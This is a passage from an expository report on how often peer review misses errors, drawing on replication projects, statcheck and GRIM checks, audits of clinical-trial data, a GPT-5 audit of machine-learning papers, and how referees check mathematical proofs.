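k must be above 1 when p is 50%, but above 99 when p is 1%. An observer who wants to make the fewest mistakes should therefore let many faint targets pass. This is dangerous when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

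The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, but about 12% when they read the same mammograms as a separate set, half of which showed cancer.

Referees' situation is somewhat different, because they expect to find something wrong. Only 15 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation on the migraine manuscript wanted to accept it as it was. Referees also spend hours on a paper, not seconds, so hasty key presses have no real equivalent in their work. The change in threshold is more likely to affect them, mostly for kinds of error they have rarely seen. A referee who has never knowingly seen invented data will probably find an innocent explanation for an odd table. If so, experiments that put many errors in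 one paper may overstate how often people report a rare one. The journal experiments didn't vary the share of flawed papers that a referee received, so they can't show whether this happens.

Wolfe and colleagues found a partial remedy. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert when targets became rare again. A journal could try something similar by giving referees papers with planted errors and telling them afterwards what they missed.

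Detection can also decline during long periods of monitoring. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

This resembles refereeing much less. A double step lasts only a moment, but an error stays on the page, and a referee can take a break and reread the passage. The comparison is better for someone who has to get through dozens of similar reports in a day, though even then attention doesn't necessarily decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening with more than a million women, in which two people read each woman's mammograms. In randomly chosen batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first,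 so that the two would not be tired for the same cases. This did not increase the number of cancers found, and there was no sign that detection fell as readers worked through a batch.

### The load on referees in 2026

The largest AI conferences have rapidly recruited referees. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Submissions per committee member therefore fell by about a third. After the organisers removed papers that broke the rules, 22,977 remained, and each received at least two human reviews. Members therefore wrote at least about 1.6 reviews each on average, though some probably supervise the process and write none.

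The greater worry for AAAI, then, is who the new referees are. The journal studies found that senior reviewers did no better, which is somewhat reassuring, but the younger reviewers in those studies were mostly qualified doctors whom an editor had chosen. A conference that triples its committee in a year can't be so selective.

Other organisers have not found enough people. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) describes a "reviewing crisis" at the service that handles papers for the main computational linguistics conferences. The service received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, and 38% came from authors with no available publication record. Since October, each submission has needed a qualified person willing to review or help run the process. Papers without one enter a lottery for any spare capacity. One person can support two submissions, which means up to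 ten reviews, or 60 hours of work at six hours per review.

ICLR has grown even faster. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions for its 2027 meeting at 60,000 and shared a post in which Denny Zhou said the meeting had received more submissions than all the earlier ones combined.

Journals have trouble persuading people to review. On ScholarOne, a widely used system for handling manuscripts, referees accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New report highlights trends and challenges peer review* (2026). Editors now send about 4.5 invitations for each review they secure. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, as Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* reports.

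These figures don't show that each referee is doing more work. Invitations slightly more than doubled while the acceptance rate halved, so the number of accepted invitations may have barely changed. Because the pool of referees also grew by 54%, people in it may be accepting fewer reviews on average. Individuals can still be overloaded, and many referees also review for journals that use other systems.

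Some papers now go unread. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that could not keep up with submissions and rejected his paper for that reason. He had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months. In the earlier worked example, unread papers passed, which raised the share of flawed papers among those accepted. Rejecting papers at random doesn't raise that share, but it removes sound papers as readily as flawed ones, and authors can still post either kind online.

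Authors may not have checked their papers closely either. An editor of the journal TMLR invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review, and most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

Referees also use AI to save time, sometimes against the rules. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, which weakens the comparison. The experiment also didn't measure how many errors the reviewers found.

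### Papers judged by two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review.

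If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the papers, and each would reject three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed only slightly more often than that.

These figures measure how consistently committees decide, not how often they miss errors. Two committees count as consistent if they overlook the same fatal flaw and accept the paper, and as inconsistent if they notice the same weakness but disagree about its importance. NeurIPS also has to reject most submissions, so many of its decisions are about which sound papers are the most interesting.

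The two experiments give a rough check on the effects of the conference's growth. Submissions rose from about 1,700 in 2014 to more than 9,000 in 2021, but the committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014. However, the conference also changed in other ways over those seven years, and referees could have missed more errors without disagreeing more about which papers to accept.

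## What large replication projects show about errors that referees missed

Two committees can agree about a paper and both be wrong, so a more direct test is to repeat the study with new data. Since 2015, large groups of researchers have done this for several hundred published findings, and roughly half did not recur. Referees had passed these papers, but not every failure should be counted as an error they missed, because a finding can fail to replicate for reasons that no referee could have seen in the manuscript.

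### What a failed replication can mean

Suppose one team reports that a breathing exercise improves memory, and a second team repeats the experiment and finds no improvement. The first team may have made a mistake that a careful referee could have caught, such as giving the exercise group an easier test. Random variation may have put the exercise group ahead even though the exercise does nothing. Both results may be right, if the exercise helps the tired students in the first experiment but not the rested adults in the second. Or the second team may have made a mistake.

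Many replications can fail through luck alone. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, in studies with 50% power (a 50% chance of detecting a real effect). They will get significant results for 50 of the true ideas and, at the usual 5% threshold, 45 of the 900 false ones. If journals publish only significant results, 45 of the 95 published findings will be flukes. Replications with 95% power would then confirm about 49 of the 95 findings, or 51%, even though nobody made an error. If half of the original ideas were true, 87% of the published findings would replicate.

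In general, if a share π of the ideas is true, the studies have power w and the threshold is α, the share of significant findings that are true is

πw / [πw + (1 − π)α]

The replication rate therefore depends on how bold the ideas and how large the studies were, as well as how many mistakes people made. The assumption about journals is fairly realistic. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, estimated that about 90% of the 3,066 claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant.

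Selecting for significant results also exaggerates effect sizes. When a study has 50% power, only the larger half of its possible estimates reach significance, and these overstate the true effect by about 40% on average. With 20% power, the significant estimates average more than double the true effect. So a replication that finds an effect half as large as the original doesn't prove that the original researchers did anything wrong, though their study may have been too small.

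A successful replication doesn't rule out an error either. If the original and replication teams use the same faulty memory test, both may get the same wrong answer. So the share of findings that fail to replicate could be higher or lower than the share of papers with errors.

### The main replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. The teams used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans. Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from leading economics journals in 2016 and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. The magazine Orbiter reported that 13 of the 21 replicated.

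Experiments in laboratory biology have proved harder to repeat. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of 56 laboratories, repeated experiments from a broad sample of Brazilian biomedical papers. It used three common methods, including a maze test of anxiety in rodents, and tried to have three laboratories repeat each experiment.

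The newest and broadest effort is SCORE, which involved 865 researchers and was funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Tyner and colleagues ran its replications of 164 papers, published from 2009 to 2018 in fields from economics to education. In the table, a replication counts as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

| Project | Findings compared | Successful | Effect size compared with the original |
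|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | About half |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 experiments | 61% | About two thirds |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% | About half |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 effects | 43% | 85% smaller |
| Biomedicine in Brazil | 45 experiments | 20% | 90% smaller |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 58% smaller |

The projects measured effect sizes in different ways, so the last column gives only a rough comparison. The success rates also depend on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the SCORE replications and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, which often won't happen when the effect is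 real but the original study exaggerated it.

Even a large replication can miss a real effect if the original study overestimated its size. The typical SCORE replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original one. If the true effect was half that size, its power would have been only about 64%. Some of the failed replications therefore probably missed real effects that were smaller than originally reported.

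Differences in conditions are harder to rule out, particularly in biology. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their written protocols in 95% of the replications, most often because cells or animals behaved unexpectedly. A committee that had not seen the results excluded 53 of the 143 replications because of these departures and other problems, such as small samples. But the success rate was about the same with or without the excluded replications.

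When several laboratories repeat the same experiment, their results also show roughly how much conditions matter. If differences between laboratories explained all the failures to replicate, a replication should differ from the original about as much as from another replication. In Brazil, replications of the same experiment often disagreed considerably, but they differed somewhat more from the original. This suggests that some of the failures were due to luck, selective reporting or mistakes in the published studies, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

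Missing information can prevent a replication. The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed only 50. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found the public data needed to calculate effect sizes for only 4 of the 193. Referees could have noticed that these papers left out basic statistics, so the project uncovered omissions that had passed review, even where nobody could test the result.

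The replicators also overlooked their own errors. After compiling the data, the Brazilian coordinators asked each laboratory to check its results. Errors still turned up in later discussions, so the coordinators went through every data sheet again and revised the data for 26 replications, or 18% of the total.

### Reproductions and errors in code

A reproduction is a better way to look for errors than a replication because it uses the original data. If the same analysis of the same data gives a different number, somebody has made a mistake, or the authors have not fully described or shared what they did. Luck in sampling or a change of participants cannot explain the difference.

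Miske, Abatayo and colleagues carried out SCORE's reproductions, reported in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (2026). They looked for the data behind 600 papers and could obtain it from the authors for only about a quarter. They tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, which allowed effects to differ by up to 15% (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The team could therefore confirm results at least approximately for only about 17.5% of the 600 papers.

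Not all of the failures come from errors in the papers. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of the papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with only 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The second group is unlikely to have contained so many more wrong numbers. More often, the analysts probably could not work out from the text exactly which records the authors had used and how those records had been processed.

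Getting the same result by rerunning a paper's code doesn't show that the analysis was right, because code with a mistake will usually give the same wrong answer every time. Someone has to read the code to find such mistakes. The Institute for Replication, a group that organises mass reproductions, arranged this for 110 articles from 12 leading economics and political science journals. Many of the teams chose a paper and studied its files before meeting at one-day "replication games". They spent an average of 13 days on each paper, though this varied enormously.

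Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, report that replication teams reproduced about 85% of the results but found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. If both figures describe the same papers, at least a tenth of them contained a coding error even though their results reproduced. Some authors had duplicated large numbers of observations, and others had mislabelled who received the treatment or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not all of the errors affected the conclusions.

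Referees missed these errors, and at most of the journals so did a data editor, whose staff rerun the authors' code before publication. Among the 62 journals in SCORE's reproduction study, the share that checked reproducibility rose from 3% in 2018 to 19% by mid-2025. These checks catch missing files and misreported numbers, but not code that analyses the wrong thing.

Referees seldom see the data or code, and few could spend close to 13 days on them, so the 25% figure doesn't measure how often referees miss errors. The true share of papers with coding errors is probably higher than 25%, because the teams may have missed some errors, and only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code used to clean it.

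The sample favours careful authors, since every journal in it required them to share their data and code. The teams usually picked their papers from a shortlist and may have preferred ones that looked suspicious, but only 3.6% of teams gave doubts about the main results as a reason, so such choices probably didn't raise the error rate much.

The teams also tested whether results survived reasonable changes to the analysis, such as dropping outliers or adjusting for different characteristics of the participants. Of the originally significant results, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. The rate was 64% when teams changed the sample and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. More experienced teams found the results to be less robust, perhaps because they knew better where an analysis was fragile.

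A result that doesn't survive such a change is not necessarily an error, because a trivial change can make a barely significant result nonsignificant. The median effect in the new analyses was 99% of the published size, and only three studies lost all of their significant results. These tests mainly show that the authors could have reached a weaker conclusion by making different but equally defensible choices.

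In SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original effect size only 34% of the time. A referee can ask for another analysis, but can't tell from the manuscript how many others the authors tried and didn't report.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Referees who miss what is wrong with a paper might still sense that its findings are unreliable. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict the results of replications. One method is a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out only if a finding replicates. If a share that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively give the finding roughly a 30% chance of replicating.

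Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on the outcomes of 41 of the psychology replications. The final prices predicted the right outcome 71% of the time, while the same people's answers to a survey before trading were right 58% of the time. Someone who predicted failure for every study in the psychology project, without reading any of them, would have been right about 64% of the time, so the markets' 71% is less impressive than it looks.

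Later forecasts gave similar results. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, by Gordon, Pfeiffer and colleagues, combined the forecasts from four projects, including the psychology one and both of Camerer's. In 2021 the same group reported that the markets correctly predicted the results for 73% of the 103 findings from these projects. In the 2018 project, traders expected on average about 63% of the findings to replicate, and 62% did. The traders were therefore neither too trusting nor too cynical overall, though they could have got the average right without knowing which findings would fail.

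SCORE collected forecasts for 3,000 papers from a prediction market and from groups who discussed each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The market was right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. When one finding replicated and another didn't, each method gave the one that replicated a higher chance about 76% of the time. With so few replications, each accuracy figure could easily be off by more than 10 percentage points.

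Laypeople can predict better than chance whether a study will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers gave laypeople short, plain descriptions of 27 social science studies (interview in Social Science Space, *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication*, 2020). The laypeople predicted 59% of the outcomes correctly, and 67% when the descriptions also explained how strong the statistical evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for experienced groups over beginners.

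One likely reason for the forecasters' success is that social science findings are often about everyday behaviour, so people can ask themselves whether an effect sounds plausible. Another is that the paper usually shows how strong the original evidence was. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of this evidence predicted replication better than the experience and expertise of the people who ran the studies. A tiny sample and a p-value just below the 5% threshold are reasons for doubt even if the authors made no mistake.

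Such clues are less helpful in laboratory biology, where few people have useful intuitions about how a particular line of cells will respond to a drug. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast the cancer project's first replications. On average, they gave the findings a 75% chance of reaching significance again, but none of the five with results did. Forecasters in the Brazilian project were also too optimistic, although the experiments they rated higher tended to produce stronger evidence when repeated.

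People can correctly forecast whether a paper will replicate without finding an error in it. Someone who gives a paper a 30% chance of replicating has not identified anything for the authors to fix or the editor to verify. Forecasters may also doubt a true finding because it is surprising, or trust a plausible one that rests on miscoded data. If a replication would repeat the original study's flaw, as with the borrowed memory test, a perfect forecaster would predict success without mentioning the flaw.

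This also makes it harder to conclude from failed replications that referees carelessly overlooked errors. Referees have much the same clues as forecasters, so they may have suspected that a finding was fragile and recommended it anyway because it was interesting, and the journals may have accepted that risk.

Forecasts are most useful for deciding what to check when there is too little time to check everything, and even mediocre ones can help. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 findings would fail to replicate, and that forecasters classify 70% of each kind correctly. They would flag 35 of the bad findings and 15 of the good ones. A team with time for 20 replications would expect to catch 14 bad findings by choosing from the flagged papers, compared with 10 by choosing at random. If only 10 of the 100 findings were bad, the team would expect to catch about 4 instead of 2. A flag shouldn't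 be enough to reject a paper, though, because in this second case about four out of five flagged findings would replicate.

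## Automated consistency checks of published papers

Replication teams need days or months per paper, but a program can find some errors almost instantly. Papers often print numbers that must agree, such as a test statistic and the p-value calculated from it, so anyone can redo the calculation without the data. Researchers have run such checks on tens of thousands of papers.

### Recomputing p-values

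Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a free program called statcheck in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Statcheck converts an article to plain text and searches for test results in American Psychological Association (APA) format. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that usually reflects the sample size) and compares it with the printed value.

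Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, where t is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom. A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055. But the authors may have rounded t from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which would give p-values from .0498 to .0613. Part of that range is below .05, so statcheck accepts the result. If the paper had reported t as 2.00, the unrounded value would be between 1.995 and 2.005, and the p-value would be about .055 throughout. Statcheck would then flag an inconsistency, and would classify it as gross because correcting the p-value would make a significant result non-significant.

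Statcheck found readable results in 16,695 of 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. Of these 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency. Among the 258,105 individual results, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The rates per article are higher because an article with many tests has more chances to contain an error. For example, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency but one of the lowest error rates per p-value. Contrary to some earlier research, the error rate per p-value did not rise over the years studied and may have fallen.

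The errors slightly favoured significant findings. Gross inconsistencies made up 1.56% of the results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Some authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose or double-checked disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Replacing the printed p-values with the recalculated ones would lower the share of significant results only from 76.6% to 74.4%.

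Even a gross inconsistency doesn't prove that a conclusion is wrong. If someone types a test statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck will flag the p-value even though it is correct. The program also can't distinguish tests of the paper's main hypothesis from minor preliminary checks.

### The dispute over statcheck

In 2016 researchers began posting statcheck's reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers that was best known for exposing fraud. After the program flagged two of his papers, Schmidt (2016) objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. Researchers often adjust p-values upwards, for example because they ran many tests or the data violated an assumption of the test. In one of the papers, Schmidt's team had made such an adjustment but printed the original degrees of freedom, as was customary. Statcheck recalculated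 the p-values without the adjustment, so its results didn't match the printed ones.

Across the two papers, the program found 5 real errors and raised 30 false alarms. The papers are not a fair sample, since they were chosen because their author was angry about them. More generally, Schmidt pointed out that a paper will pass if its authors leave out an adjustment they should have made, because the p-values will still match.

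Nuijten and colleagues had originally thought statistical adjustments such as Bonferroni's were too rare to matter, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni". Schmidt found it in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his own computer. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the developers conceded that adjustments were more common than they had estimated, but concluded that these did not explain the high error rates in psychology.

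The same study put statcheck's detection rate between 85.3% and 100%, depending on the settings and assumptions. Using the study's data, Schmidt calculated a rate of only 51.8%. He estimated that 56 of the 1,120 results were wrong, and statcheck had correctly flagged 29 of them. The program could not read 435 of the results. If errors were as common among those as among the rest, they would account for about 22 of the 27 missed errors, and statcheck would have caught 29 of the 34 errors in the results it could read, or 85.3%. Both figures can be right, but Schmidt's is more relevant to someone who wants to know what share of a paper's errors the program will find. By his count, 19 of its 48 flags were false alarms.

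Small differences in format can make statcheck miss a result. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short pieces of text. It overlooked results with a semicolon instead of a comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or an effect size before the p-value. Some typing errors therefore cause statcheck to skip a result instead of flagging it. Böschen, who had written a rival program, made up the examples himself, so they don't show how often such problems occur in real papers. But they are a good reason not to assume a paper's statistics are right because statcheck flagged nothing.

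False alarms do less harm before publication, when authors can explain them privately. PsychOpen, a nonprofit publishing platform, uses statcheck at this stage. To test whether this reduces errors, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two psychology journals that had added statcheck to peer review with two similar journals that had not. They used more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistencies, including those that affected statistical significance, fell in both pairs of journals, but considerably more steeply in the pair that used statcheck.

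This is fairly good evidence that statcheck helps, although the journals chose whether to adopt it and may have tightened other standards at the same time. The evidence doesn't show that the conclusions of the journals' papers became more reliable, because an author can pass statcheck by correcting a p-value while leaving a badly chosen test unchanged.

### Means that cannot exist

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced an even simpler check that needs only a mean and a sample size. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose 28 people each rate their mood with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their total must also be a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19 or 5.20, so a paper that reports either mean must contain an error. The stem-cell trial's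 figure of 18.1% of 200 patients was impossible for the same reason.

The check works best for small samples. With 28 people, a mean can have only 28 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99. If a wrong mean is equally likely to have any ending, the check will catch it 72% of the time. For a sample of n people, where n is below 100, the chance is

1 − n/100

With 100 or more people, every two-decimal ending is possible, so the check finds nothing. It can also fail if the researchers average several questions per person. With 28 people and four questions, they divide the total by 28 × 4 = 112, so any ending could occur.

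A related test called GRIMMER checks standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. If 28 answers add up to 145, and their squares add up to S, the standard deviation is

√[(S − 145²/28) / 27]

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 5.18 and a standard deviation of 1.20 for 28 whole-number scores. The mean implies that the scores add up to 145, which is odd. Squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so the sum of the squared scores must also be an odd whole number. A standard deviation of 1.20 would require that sum to be between about 789.4 and 790.1. The only whole number in that range is 790, which is even, so the reported mean and standard deviation can't both be right.

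Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply GRIM to 71 of them. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 appeared to contain several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for 9. All 9 articles contained at least one reporting error, and 3 needed extensive corrections. The researchers who did not share their data may have made worse errors, or may just have kept less organized files.

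An impossible mean can result from a typo, from a few participants skipping the question, or from fabrication, and these can't be told apart from the mean alone. If a researcher invents a complete set of answers and correctly calculates the statistics from them, all the printed numbers will agree, and neither statcheck nor GRIM will detect a problem.

### Trials checked against their raw data

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for invented data in clinical trials, beginning with a check that uses only the published paper. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups' average ages, heights and weights should differ only by chance. Groups that are much too similar or too different suggest that something went wrong. Carlisle applied this check to 5,087 trials and found about 80 that raised concern (Akst, *More Than 1 Percent of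 Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed*).

Carlisle found far more problems when he had each patient's data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He counted copied graphs, duplicated patients, impossible values and incorrect calculations as "false data", so some cases were probably honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data would have led a journal to retract it.

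| Material available | Trials | False data found | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Paper and patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of having the data, because at first Carlisle requested it only for trials that already looked suspicious. A fairer comparison includes every submission before and after March 2019, when the journal began routinely requesting data from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. The share of trials with patient data rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Among trials from mainland China, he found false data in 4 of 47 before the change and 23 of 49 after it. The trials are unlikely to have become so much worse at that moment.

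Patient data helps because it gives a checker much more to examine. A typical paper reported averages for about five characteristics of the patients before treatment, while the typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured cells by value to reveal repetition, sorted the rows in different ways, looked for repeated sequences and recalculated the published results. At the usual threshold for investigating a trial, the earlier check on group averages would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

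Having the data didn't make the work easy. One spreadsheet contained repeated sequences of numbers that Carlisle didn't notice until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Another trial went through five revisions and was published before the journal asked for its data. The spreadsheet had 536 rows, and Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on it. The copied blocks became obvious only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

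Carlisle acknowledged that his categories reflect his own opinion. He knew where each trial came from and who had written it, and he was less inclined to trust authors who had submitted a zombie trial before. Another judge might have classified some trials differently. But copied blocks of patient data are hard to explain innocently, and Carlisle believed he had missed some false data.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, examined whether the bad trials could have been identified from the papers alone. They studied 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's sample, 35 of which had problems serious enough for retraction. The journal had patient data for all 35. These trials tended to have fewer authors and all took place at a single hospital or centre, but these features didn't reliably identify them. A standard assessment of the trials' methods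 didn't help either, since anyone who invents data can also describe an excellent method. It rated 34% of the 35 as having a high risk of bias, compared with 44% of trials with milder problems.

Editors can get raw data more easily than later readers can. Authors gave the SCORE project data for only about a quarter of the published papers it chose. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that *Anaesthesia* requested data and code for 68 trials while deciding whether to publish them. Authors supplied data for 59 (87%) and code for 24 (35%). For six trials, the authors reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, before anyone had checked their files.

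For research with serious consequences, a checker should ask for the raw data before accepting the paper, and should have time to study it. The data won't expose every fabrication. Carlisle caught many of the false trials because somebody had copied and pasted patients' data, and a careful forger, or a program that generates realistic data, could avoid leaving such traces.

### An AI audit of machine-learning papers

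Few journals outside psychology use the format that statcheck reads, and machine-learning papers contain equations, proofs and algorithms that no simple formula can check. A language model can read all of these. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 in their December 2025 audit of 2,500 published papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent numbers. Another copy rechecked each reported mistake, removed apparent false alarms and marked which of the rest might be substantive.

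| Venue | Mistakes flagged per paper, earliest year | Mistakes flagged per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Part of the rise at NeurIPS could come from longer files, because in 2024 the conference began requiring authors to put appendices in the main document. But the number of flagged mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive one still rose when the team checked only the first ten pages of each paper. Recent papers may also fit more equations and results into ten pages, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that authors have become more careless.

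The study's own authors confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 flags, as described earlier, and they looked only at 60 papers in which it had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake. The checker's precision might differ for other papers. Many of the false alarms came from faulty text conversion. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign from a correct formula, and the checker reported the altered formula as an error.

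The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper and can often suggest a correction. It proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of those corrections to be right. According to the study's abstract, the checker correctly fixed 75.8% of the mistakes, but that is the share of proposed corrections that were right. It correctly fixed 65% of the 240 mistakes.

People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be potentially substantive. The share across all 2,500 papers is probably much lower, because the 60 papers were chosen for containing such a mistake. The checker itself graded 76 as potentially substantive, about 1.3 per paper. Only about 27% of all papers had any flag with that grade, so the average over the full set would be about 0.34 per paper. If the checker was equally precise on the other papers, about 3.9 of its flags per paper were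 real mistakes, and it graded only about one in eleven of those as substantive.

A substantive mistake can also leave the paper's conclusion intact. Bianchi and colleagues counted as substantive any mistake that could change some of the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. One such mistake was an invalid step in a proof, which undermined three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Another paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100, which might not affect its findings.

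The total number of mistakes is therefore a weak measure of how many papers reach wrong conclusions. A wrong figure number counts the same as a false theorem, and the total tends to be higher for papers with more checkable details. The psychology results have the same weakness, since half of the articles contained an inconsistent p-value but only about an eighth contained one that affected significance.

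The audit also excluded many of the most important errors, because the team told the checker not to comment on experimental design. For example, researchers might spend weeks tuning their own method and hardly any time tuning the older methods they compare it with. Their paper could then wrongly conclude that the new method is better, even if it contained no objective mistakes.

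## Errors in mathematical proofs and machine-checked proofs

A referee who follows every step of a mathematical proof can in principle confirm the result from the paper alone, because there is no data to withhold. This should make mathematics the easiest field to referee, but many referees do not follow every step.

### What referees check

For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) asked 27 editors of mathematics journals what they expected of referees, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who gave an opinion on checking proofs, six thought a referee should check all of them in detail and five thought checking some was enough, though one of the six added that checking some was realistically sufficient. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, but this figure reflects a few people's impressions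 and doesn't measure how often referees detect errors.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and about 100 referees' reports. Most papers get a single referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours on the review. Referees usually start with the outline of the argument and then study the steps where they expect difficulty. One said he could open a 70-page paper on a famous question at page 37, because he had worked on the problem and knew where the crucial step had to be. Referees skip steps that look plausible. Another referee admitted to simply believing the second part of a 34-page paper, because the first part was excellent and the rest seemed likely.

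This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it leaves errors in passages that look routine. Referees often find a step they can't follow and ask the author to fill the gap. They rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. Nick Katz attended Andrew Wiles's lectures on his proof of Fermat's last theorem without noticing a fundamental flaw. The flaw came to light only when he refereed the paper and emailed Wiles questions until Wiles could not answer one.

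According to the editors, mistakes in published papers are usually found when somebody tries to use the result, often by the author. Mistakes in a paper that nobody builds on may therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. If AI greatly increases the number of papers, a larger share of them may never be checked through use.

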